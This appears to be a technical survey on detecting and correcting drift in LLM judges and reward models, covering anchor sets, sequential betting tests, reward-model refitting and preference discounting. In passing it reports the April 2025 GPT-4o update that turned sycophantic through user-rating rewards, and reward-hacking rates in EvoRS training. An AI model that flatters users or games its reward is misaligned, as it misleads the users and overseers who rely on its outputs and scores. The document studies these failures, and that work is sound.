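Two successive updates of Sonnet moved the scores in opposite directions, so a newer judge can't be assumed to be harsher. Correlation with human scores doesn't reveal such shifts, since lowering every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.53 while the average essay score fell by 133 points. All the models ran on one hosted platform, so some of each shift may come from how the platform served them.

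A newer judge is not always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models on individual datasets, only two showed a reliable gain, both when moving from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to the next (4 billion). No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and the latest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses switched places.

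Scores can also change without any announced update. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that when four chatbot configurations were asked the same questions 25 days apart, their scores for presidential actions differed by 0.46 to 0.62 on average, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 between different chatbots on the same day. Some of the change over time is ordinary randomness, and some may come from news that the chatbots found through web search.

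### Scoring the same items again

Scores can fall because the product got worse or because the evaluator changed. An anchor set distinguishes the two. Its items and their human labels stay fixed, so a decline in the product can't affect them. If the evaluator's scores on these items shift by more than their usual random variation, the evaluator has changed.

Exam boards have long checked human examiners this way. In England, senior examiners choose some students' answers before marking begins and agree on a definitive mark for each. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) reports that these "seeds" typically make up about 5% of what an examiner marks. They arrive at unpredictable intervals, and the examiner doesn't know which answers they are. According to the government guide *Marking and moderation*, exam boards can stop an examiner who strays outside the agreed tolerance, and may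 re-mark or adjust that examiner's earlier work.

Comparing results across years requires a second kind of check. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, has current scorers re-mark answers from an earlier national assessment. Supervisors divide the average difference between the old and new scores by its standard error. Under the rule in NCES's *t statistics*, scoring stops if the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5. When many answers are re-marked, this rule flags about 15% of comparisons in which scoring hasn't changed. That is acceptable when a flag leads to a discussion or retraining, but a team that withdrew a product after every flag would need a rule with fewer false alarms. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess also warn in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the usual tests assume the wrong sampling model for re-marked papers.

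When developers know that a judge is about to change, they can have both versions score the same anchors and compare the results item by item. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The differences for individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. This error is too large to detect the 19-point shift in Opus reliably, and Sunkavalli estimates that detecting it would take about 100 essays. Calibrating each version of Sonnet on 100 human-scored essays usually brought the false 133-point decline to within 13 points of zero.

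The same comparison works for a retrained reward model if the anchors are pairs of responses and developers compare margins instead of scores.

### Turning anchor readings into an alarm

A silent change has no known date, so developers have to keep checking. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a method for LLM judges that does this in five steps:

1. After every few ordinary items, the current judge scores one anchor chosen at random.
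2. With judge and human scores both on a scale from 0 to 1, the program computes the rescaled gap, g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2. It is 0.5 when the two agree.
3. It compares g with a baseline, g₀, which is the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always a little generous therefore doesn't count as having drifted.
4. For each grading criterion, the program keeps two running products, called wealth, which both start at 1. After each reading it multiplies one by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) and the other by 1 + λ(g − g₀).
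5. It raises an alarm when any product reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The first product belongs to the "below" test. If the judge becomes harsher, g tends to fall below g₀, so g₀ − g is positive and this product grows. The second belongs to the "above" test and grows when the judge becomes more lenient. (Li's text lists the two directions in the opposite order, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

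The number λ is the size of the bet. The program chooses it using only earlier readings and keeps it small enough that wealth can't become negative. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g₀ on average, so each factor averages 1, as in a fair game. In 1939 Jean Ville published a proof that a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 times the starting sum. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so the test is anytime-valid, meaning developers can check the result after every reading without raising the risk of a false alarm above α.

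Suppose there are two criteria and α is 10%, so the threshold is 2 × 2 / 0.1 = 40. The baseline is 0.50, and a new version of the judge produces a gap of 0.54 on every anchor. The rescaling halves differences, so the judge's scores have risen by 0.08. With a bet of 2, the "above" product grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.04 = 1.08 at each reading. It passes 40 after 48 readings, or 240 ordinary items if the judge scores an anchor after every five of them.

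Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the test. Suppose the readings alternate between 0.16 below the baseline and 0.24 above it. They still average 0.04 above it, but a bet of 2 now multiplies wealth by 0.68 and 1.48 in turn. Wealth grows by only 0.6% per pair of readings, so the alarm takes more than 1,000 readings. A bet of 1 multiplies wealth by 0.84 and 1.24 in turn and needs only about 180 readings. Li's program therefore bets less when the readings vary more. It sets the bet, λ, to roughly the average past deviation divided by the average squared deviation, which is 0.96 here.

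Subtracting the average gap at the start from the average gap now cancels the human labels and leaves half the change in the judge's average score on the anchors. The judge's old scores would therefore be enough to detect the change. The labels are needed to decide whether the new version is closer to human judgments than the old one, and so whether to correct it or keep it.

Li's simulations reused stored scores for the unchanged judge, so the baseline was exact. A live judge may answer differently when it sees the same item again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the share of items on which a fixed judge's verdict changed between runs varied about 40-fold across judges. With an unsteady judge, a single pass over the anchors gives only an estimate of g₀, and a long-running test can eventually report the error in that estimate as drift. Averaging several passes at the start reduces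 this risk.

### Deciding what to blame

An anchor alarm alone doesn't explain a fall in the product's scores, because alarms on the anchors and on the product's scores may come at different times. Li runs a second test on the ordinary items. A cheap judge scores every item, the main judge scores a sample, and a form of prediction-powered inference tests for a fall in quality in each combination of topic and criterion.

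A harsher judge can set off both tests, and the product test may react first. The program therefore waits for a guard window of W more items before attributing the alarm to the product. If W is 300 and the product test raises an alarm at item 800, the program waits until item 1,100. If the anchor test has raised an alarm by then, even before item 800, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise the verdict is "system", meaning that the product has become worse. If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".

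If only the product has changed, the probability of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is at most α, however long the window is. The probability of the opposite mistake has no such limit and depends on which test detects a change first. Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and had it re-score only 50 anchors, one after every twentieth item. With a 50-item window, the program attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other.

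When both the judge and the product change, the verdict is still "judge", because the product test relied on the changed judge. The team must then correct or replace the judge and rescore the recent answers before it can tell whether they are worse.

### Why repeated significance tests fail

A common alternative is to run a z-test at the 5% level after each new reading, comparing the latest anchor readings with the baseline. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping windows share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows with each test.

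Change-point detectors are designed for continuous monitoring. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes their general form, in which a statistic summarizes the readings so far and an alarm sounds the first time that statistic passes a limit chosen to control false alarms. The Page–Hinkley detector, which builds on E. S. Page's 1954 work, adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total has moved far enough from its previous extreme. Li set its limit using 60 streams in which nothing had changed, a step the betting method doesn't need.

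Li compared the three methods on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Each stream had 1,200 items, with an anchor reading after every fifth item. After item 300, Li either gave the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stricter prompt or replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 and then for TL;DR. Only alarms after the change count as detections.

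| Method | False alarms without any change | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test detected changes fastest, but in 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams it raised an alarm before anything had changed. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but usually missed the new model, whose effect was small.

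### Two real changes of judge

The new model was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of the nine criteria in the two datasets. With 200 anchors, the program gave the verdict "judge" in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and it missed the change in the other ten. The median detection delay on HelpSteer2 was about 500 items, or 100 anchor readings. With 50 anchors and a reading after every twentieth item, the program detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

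The attribution rule never attributed the judge's increased leniency to a change in the product. This is only weak evidence that the rule works, because the product test detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered average scores on eight of the nine criteria, by 0.04 to 0.23. On each dataset, Li ran 60 streams in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the product also got worse. The table shows in how many of these 120 runs the program attributed the change to the product.

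| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

With the longest window, the program therefore returned "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR, where the prompt had lowered scores more and the anchors reacted sooner. In half of these runs, though, two things had gone wrong and the program reported only one.

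When only the product became worse, the program detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in two runs on each dataset.

With a short window, the monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points, the main judge's sample for 30, and the anchors for 20. The 300-item window raised the total to as much as 73%. A version costing 21% missed most real declines in the product. These figures cover only calls to the judges, not the human labels for the anchors.

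### Changes that an average hides

Li's test tracks the judge's average score on the anchors, so it can miss changes that cancel out, such as a new version scoring good answers 0.2 higher and bad answers 0.2 lower. It can also miss a change limited to one topic. If the judge scores code 0.10 lower and code makes up a fifth of the anchors, the average falls by only 0.02. Separate tests for each topic would help, but each would have fewer readings and a higher threshold.

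In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found such changes in judges that scored research proposals. They used open-weight models with fixed weights, so an unannounced change by a provider couldn't affect the results. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by only 0.11 standard deviations on average, too little to rule out chance. But it was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest.

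Mistral-Small 3.2 failed differently, giving 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each one. It was also more lenient on average than its predecessor, but correcting the average wouldn't have restored the missing distinctions between proposals. If a research pipeline had selected the top 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have replaced 59% of those selected.

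Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes into use. Developers should reject the new judge if most of its scores are identical or if it barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones. If the old and new versions agree on rankings less than repeated runs of either version agree with each other, developers should score the items again or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, they can calibrate the new scores.

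The check recommended calibration for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Calibrating on the anchors then reduced pass-or-fail disagreements between the two versions from 33% to 19% of proposals. Zhang and Yang set the check's limits after seeing some of their data, so the check still needs testing on changes that other people choose.

### New kinds of output

Frozen anchors can't reveal distribution shift, so detecting it still requires human labels on current outputs. The term "judge drift" can be confusing, because *PromptOps* (2026) uses it for a loss of agreement with people even when the judge is fixed and only the cases have changed.

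Anchors can also misstate the size of a change if they differ from ordinary items. Zhang and Yang's anchors included proposals chosen because they were clean or flawed. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on these anchors, compared with 0.11 on the wider pool.

### Human labels that go out of date

The frozen labels record what people thought at one time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing pairs of unchanged models. Visitors could choose a winner, call a tie or say both answers were bad. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

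Chen and colleagues also found the rise when they followed the same voters over time, and it remained after they accounted for measured differences in the prompts. They can't tell whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to notice more faults. But when voters did choose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

An anchor label such as "acceptable" may therefore go out of date sooner than one such as "A is better than B". If the provider updates a judge to match people's current, higher standards, the new judge will look too harsh on anchors from 2023, even though it agrees with people better than before. The alarm is correct, since the judge has changed, but going back to the old version would be a mistake. Having people relabel some of the anchors would show this.

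Fixed items can also help measure changes in the people judging them. For the eighteen models with the most data, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models to estimate the monthly changes, and subtracting these reduced the rise to 0.19 points.

### Anchors that leak into training

An anchor set also stops working if the evaluator has learned from it. If a team refits a reward model on the anchors, or adjusts a judge's prompt to match their labels, scores on the anchors will improve even if the evaluator is no better elsewhere. For a related reason, Li does not use the anchors in any calibration of the product test, and developers who also want to correct the judge need a separate set of labels.

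Public items can leak unintentionally. Zhang and Yang asked judges to identify the proposals and checked the titles they gave. The newer Qwen model recognized 29% and the older one 12%. The difference between the two versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognized proposals, but these were also older and better rated, which may explain part of the increase.

Sunkavalli looked for leaks by giving eleven judges the first 150 words of public essays and comparing their continuations with the originals. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed signs of memorization, but this test can detect only text that a model reproduces almost word for word. Private anchors that look like ordinary items are safer. Developers can replace a few at a time, having the current judge score the new anchors before the old ones are removed, so that the baseline carries over.

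## Refitting the reward model as the policy and people's preferences change

Distribution shift can make a frozen reward model less useful during policy training without setting off a drift alarm. Suppose the reward model learned mostly from comparisons between an answer that addressed the question and one that didn't, so it learned to tell these apart. After some policy training, nearly every response addresses the question, and few of the comparisons covered the differences that remain.

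In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect at several stages of training. They took 1,000 prompts, sampled two responses to each from the current policy, and computed the margin between the two scores. The variance of these margins fell as training went on. Smaller margins can weaken the training signal, since many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. But shrinking margins don't prove that the reward model is failing, because a perfect reward model would also give equal scores to responses that had become equally good. Telling the two cases apart requires judgments of the new responses.

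### Asking people about the new responses

The most direct remedy is to collect those judgments. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* and a recent textbook describe the same loop, known as online RLHF:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of new prompts.
2. People choose the better response in each pair, and developers add these choices to all the earlier ones.
3. Developers refit the reward model on the whole collection.
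4. They train the policy against the new reward model and start again.

Each round therefore adds human judgments of the kind of response the reward model currently has to score. A fixed dataset can't do this because it covers only the responses that earlier models wrote, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) also changes the third step. Among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, it favours one under which some policy could earn a very high reward. The policy then tries responses that this reward model scores highly but that people have rarely judged, and the next round of judgments corrects any scores that were too high. The textbook, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also presents this version.

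Refitting on everything becomes expensive. If each of 20 rounds adds 1,000 comparisons, a single pass through the data in every round processes 210,000 comparisons in total, although people made only 20,000. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, avoid this by using each comparison once and then discarding it. A fixed language model turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of these numbers with weights θ. Let z be the difference between the two responses' lists, and let y be 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Apart from a step that keeps the weights within set limits, the update is

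θ_new = θ − η · H⁻¹ · (σ(z·θ) − y) · z.

The term σ(z·θ) − y is the error in the predicted probability, and η sets the step size. The matrix H summarizes which kinds of difference past comparisons have covered. The more evidence there is about a kind of difference, the less one new comparison changes the weights.

Suppose θ is a single number, 0.8, instead of a list, and z is 1. The model gives the first response a 69% chance of being chosen, but the person chooses the second. With η = 1, θ falls to 0.63 if H is 4, but only to 0.78 if H is 40.

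Li and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each version learned from 6,400 comparisons, selected either at random or for the kinds of difference that earlier comparisons had covered least.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting on all data, random pairs | 69.5% | 4,876 seconds |
| Refitting on all data, chosen pairs | 69.8% | 4,982 seconds |
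| One pass, random pairs | 69.0% | 1,456 seconds |
| One pass, chosen pairs | 70.4% | 1,489 seconds |

The accuracies varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points between runs, so only the gain in speed is clear. The pairs came from a fixed dataset that an AI model had labelled, so the experiment didn't involve a changing policy or new human judgments. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, the final version of the paper, adds a second language model and a second dataset.

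The method has two limits when the policy changes a lot. It can only reweight the 4,096 numbers, so it can't learn a distinction they don't capture. H also never shrinks, so each new comparison tends to count for less, which is a disadvantage if people's preferences change.

### Spreading unlabelled responses apart

*MetaRM* uses the policy's new responses without asking anyone to judge them. Each update has four steps:

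1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, and measure how far apart the reward model's scores are.
2. Make a trial change to the reward model's parameters that spreads these scores further apart.
3. Using the trial parameters, calculate how the ordinary training loss on the original human comparisons would change the model.
4. Return to the parameters from before the trial, and apply that change to them.

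The spread for k responses is 2/k² times the sum of σ(|score_i − score_j|) over all pairs. Repeating the four steps favours parameters that fit the old comparisons after an update that separates the new responses' scores. The steps use no new human judgments, and the spread doesn't indicate which of two new responses is better, so that information has to come from the old comparisons.

Dou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model in several rounds, updating the reward model before each one. People then compared the model's responses to 100 prompts with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

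| Round | Harmlessness: wins / losses | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

With 100 prompts, a fall of 4 points could easily be chance, but GPT-4's verdicts also became less favorable in the same rounds on all three tasks. In the dialogue experiments, the reward kept rising in the fourth round, so the reward model's scores didn't show when to stop. Dou and colleagues say they still need people or GPT-4 to determine that.

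The best round also beat a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with 54% to 67% wins and 5% to 27% losses in human judgments. But this compares the best of several rounds with a single round. The paper doesn't report results for several rounds with an unmodified reward model, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

### Reading the policy's internal states

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states in a policy's deeper layers were more similar for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels. Their method, R2M, therefore gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy does.

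R2M's reward model combines its usual summary of a response with a second one extracted from the hidden states. The usual summary has all the weight at first, and its share falls gradually to a set minimum. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring one. These labels come from the reward model's own ranking, so they add no new human judgment. To save computation, R2M updates only the scoring layer and the layers that read the hidden states.

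A second term in the loss is meant to widen the differences between scores that have become nearly identical. But it first standardizes the scores for each prompt, so doubling every margin would leave it unchanged. It instead favours a pattern in which one response stands out above the rest.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test with an LLM judge, for policies that started from Llama-3-8B.

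| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Reward model with extra training on labelled pairs, then frozen | 30.5% |
| Reward model updated on its own rankings, without hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

Since noise did worse than the frozen reward model, the hidden states must carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback also rose. It started at 72.3%, fell to about 69% when Huang and colleagues first connected the untrained layers, and ended at 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. But these figures measure agreement with an AI model's labels, so they don't show that the reward model came to agree more with people.

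### Comparing responses with an expected score

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also let a reward model learn from the policy's responses without new labels. Their method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this prediction as good and those below it as bad, and ignores those too close to it. It then trains the reward model to score the good ones further above the prediction and the bad ones further below. Finally, it updates the prediction and trains the policy with the new scores.

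Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.5, 1.3 and 0.2, and the predicted average is 1.25. If SAVE excludes responses within 0.4 points of the prediction, it uses only the first and last. The cutoff shrinks during training, so SAVE would later use all four and count the first three as good, even if the third is only average.

Wang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, whose accuracy averaged 76.0% over six benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, SAVE raised the average to 77.3%. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 76.7%, compared with 76.4% after more training on an existing preference dataset. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as R2M does, barely improved accuracy. When the policy was kept frozen, the average fell from 77.3% to 76.5%, which suggests that a changing policy supplies more useful examples.

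Replacing the predicted average of the responses' scores with the actual average lowered accuracy to about 69%. This is surprising, because the prediction is trained to match the actual average.

The improvement was smallest on PPE Preference, which consists of people's votes and so reflects human opinion most directly. Accuracy there rose by 0.2 points with one policy and fell by 0.9 with the other. An LLM judge did rate a new policy higher when it was trained with the improved reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original reward model. R2M reached 52.0% in the same test, a much smaller gain than in its own paper.

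### Revising a judge's rubric and scoring rules

Some developers use an LLM judge with a written rubric as the reward, especially for tasks such as fiction, where no reference answer exists. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises such a reward system during training. After every five policy updates, an AI agent examines recent responses and how each part of the system scored them. If the agent finds a fault, it proposes several changes. *EvoRS* then rescores the same responses under each proposal and adopts the one that best repairs the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound. If no proposal helps, the system stays the same.

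The agent can change the scoring rules as well as the criteria. For example, if the policy starts inventing statistics, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower a response's overall score, whereas a separate penalty can lower it sharply.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay, then averaged the scores of three other LLM judges. The reward-hacking rate measures how often responses showed patterns known to exploit a judge.

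| Reward system | Writing score | Roleplay score | Reward hacking: writing | Reward hacking: roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| EvoRS's final system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – | – |

EvoRS gained 2.1 points on writing and 4.8 on roleplay over the original model. The system in the last row already included every revision the agent had made, yet it did little better than the simple fixed rubric, so the revisions seem to help because they come when the policy's faults appear. Changing only the criteria gave 56.6 on writing and 61.2 on roleplay, so most of the roleplay gain depended on changing the scoring rules too.

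These updates use no human labels. The agent, the judge that provides the reward, and the judges in the final test are all language models, so a shift toward a preference they share would look like an improvement.

### Checking calibration during training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) directly measured whether an evaluator's probabilities stayed accurate while a policy trained on them. The evaluator is a language model with about 27 billion parameters and an added output layer that assigns probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question. It works like an LLM judge and was not trained on preference data. For each answer to a math problem, the researchers asked the evaluator whether the final result was correct, averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options, and applied Platt scaling.

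About a hundred labels were enough for this correction in tests on fixed data, but the training runs used 1,024. The labels recorded whether four other models' answers were correct, so they contained no human preferences. The fitted correction lowers a stated 80% to 71%. Agnihotri and Kapoor then froze the correction and trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps.

The researchers checked all 25,600 answers the policy generated in each run against an answer key withheld from the evaluator. For comparison, they ran an ordinary LLM judge with the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration labels, and read its probabilities for the two options in the usual way.

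| Measure | Calibrated decision reward | Ordinary LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average probability minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on new problems after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy's accuracy was 72.2% before training. It rose to 76.9% with the answer key as the reward and to 72.8% with random rewards, so the evaluator's judgments caused most of the improvement. The 1.3-point difference between the two evaluators could be due to chance, because each had only one run.

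Calibration failed on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The evaluator now gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

Both errors probably arose because the share of correct answers differed from the 36% in the calibration data. In the main run, the untrained policy had solved 69% of the problems in at least half of its attempts, so a correction fitted at 36% was too pessimistic. On the hard problems, the share was 17%, so the correction was too optimistic. If nothing else had changed, a stated probability of 50% should have become 27%.

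A uniform error would have done little harm, because the training algorithm compares answers to the same problem. But the evaluator also separated right from wrong answers less sharply than an answer key, which gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With partial credit for good steps included, its rewards averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key, although this gap could also be chance.

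Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They haven't tested this during training, but a similar refit with a hundred new labels reduced the calibration error on programming from 0.142 to 0.090. The original correction had also worked badly there.

### Giving older comparisons less weight

People's preferences can change as well as the policy's responses, and a label that was right when someone gave it may then be wrong. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with this by discounting old comparisons. If the current time step is T and a person made a comparison at step t, its loss becomes

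γ^(T − t − 1) · (−log σ(m)),

where m is the margin, as in the ordinary log loss, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Son and colleagues apply this to DPO, but the same weights work for a separate reward model. The table shows them for γ = 0.95, the value in several of their experiments.

| Steps older than the newest comparisons | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
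| 99 | 0.006 |

Suppose developers collect the same number of comparisons at each of 100 steps. For the first 80 steps, 80% of people prefer a formal answer to a casual one, and for the last 20 steps only 30% do. An ordinary fit predicts that 70% prefer the formal answer. The discount gives the last 20 steps 65% of the total weight, which lowers the prediction to 48%. The model now narrowly favours the casual answer, but its prediction is still well above the current 30%.

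When preferences haven't changed, discounting makes estimates less precise because it gives less weight to older data that are still valid. With γ = 0.95, a discounted average over 100 steps is only as precise as an equally weighted average over about 39, so its standard error is 1.6 times what equal weighting of all 100 would give. Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on the policy's shortfall in reward that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) with n comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume constant preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than four times. The loss may be small in practice, since the discounted method was as accurate as ordinary DPO when Son and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with constant preferences.

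The tests of the discounted method used simulated changes in preference. In the first, one reward model labelled the older pairs and a different one labelled the newer pairs. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, the discounted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. In another test, the labels moved gradually from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy on the final opinions was above 60% with the discount and around 55% without it.

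In a third set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 of 100 and 0.76 for one at step 81. Real developers would find it harder to choose γ because they rarely know that date. A strong discount also erases what a model learned about rare subjects, even if nobody has changed their mind about them. Judging by the Chatbot Arena votes, comparisons seem to go out of date more slowly than ratings, so they may need less discounting.

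### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

Giving recent feedback more weight helps only if that feedback measures what developers want. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported, the company said the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

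This can happen without any change to the main reward model. In an invented example, that model scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the model's scores, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.10 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.2.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove a preference for flattery that many users share. The ratings also record users' immediate reactions. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy, because the GPT-4o update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several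 changes may have contributed together.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before the launch. But these A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to favour a model that had learned to please users. The company's other evaluations also missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users.

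## When the evaluator's errors enter its own reference

Suppose an LLM judge scores flattering answers 0.3 points too high, and did the same a year ago. A flattering answer that deserves 3.0 got 3.3 then and gets 3.3 now. The difference is zero, just as it would be for an unbiased judge. If a score is true quality plus bias, subtracting an item's old score from its new one removes the true quality and leaves only the change in bias, so the comparison can't reveal a bias that hasn't changed.

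Random errors are easier to find than constant ones because they vary when the evaluator scores the same output again. Repeated scoring exposes them, and averaging reduces them. Developers who check an evaluator only against its own history will tend to remove its random errors and keep its constant ones. If they also refit the evaluator on its old scores, as in self-rewarding training, the constant errors become part of the training target.

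### How a bias settles or grows

A simple model, made up here for illustration and not fitted to any data, shows how much human labels can help. Let b(t) be the evaluator's bias in round t, for example the number of points by which it overrates flattering answers. In each round, developers refit the evaluator on a mixture of human labels, with weight w, and its own earlier scores, with weight 1 − w. The human labels have a bias h of their own. Each round also adds a new bias d, perhaps because the policy has found new ways to flatter. Then

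b(t + 1) = (1 − w) · b(t) + w · h + d.

The bias stops changing when b(t + 1) equals b(t). Calling that value b gives w · b = w · h + d, so

b = h + d/w.

With w = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the evaluator ends up 0.2 points more biased than the people who label its data. If their bias is 0.05, the evaluator's bias approaches 0.25. An evaluator that starts with no bias reaches 0.13 after 7 rounds and 0.23 after 22.

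| Weight on human labels (w) | Final bias above the human bias, for d = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0 | No limit |

Without human labels, the equation becomes b(t + 1) = b(t) + d. With d = 0.02, the bias grows by 0.02 each round and is one point higher after 50 rounds. If d is zero, the original bias stays the same. Giving human labels more weight reduces d/w but not h, the bias that the raters share.

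Comparing successive versions would be misleading here. With w = 0.1, the bias rises by 0.025 in the first round but by only 0.0025 in the 23rd, so successive versions agree most closely when the bias is near its maximum. Comparing the latest version with the first would show how much the bias has grown since, but not how much the first version already had.

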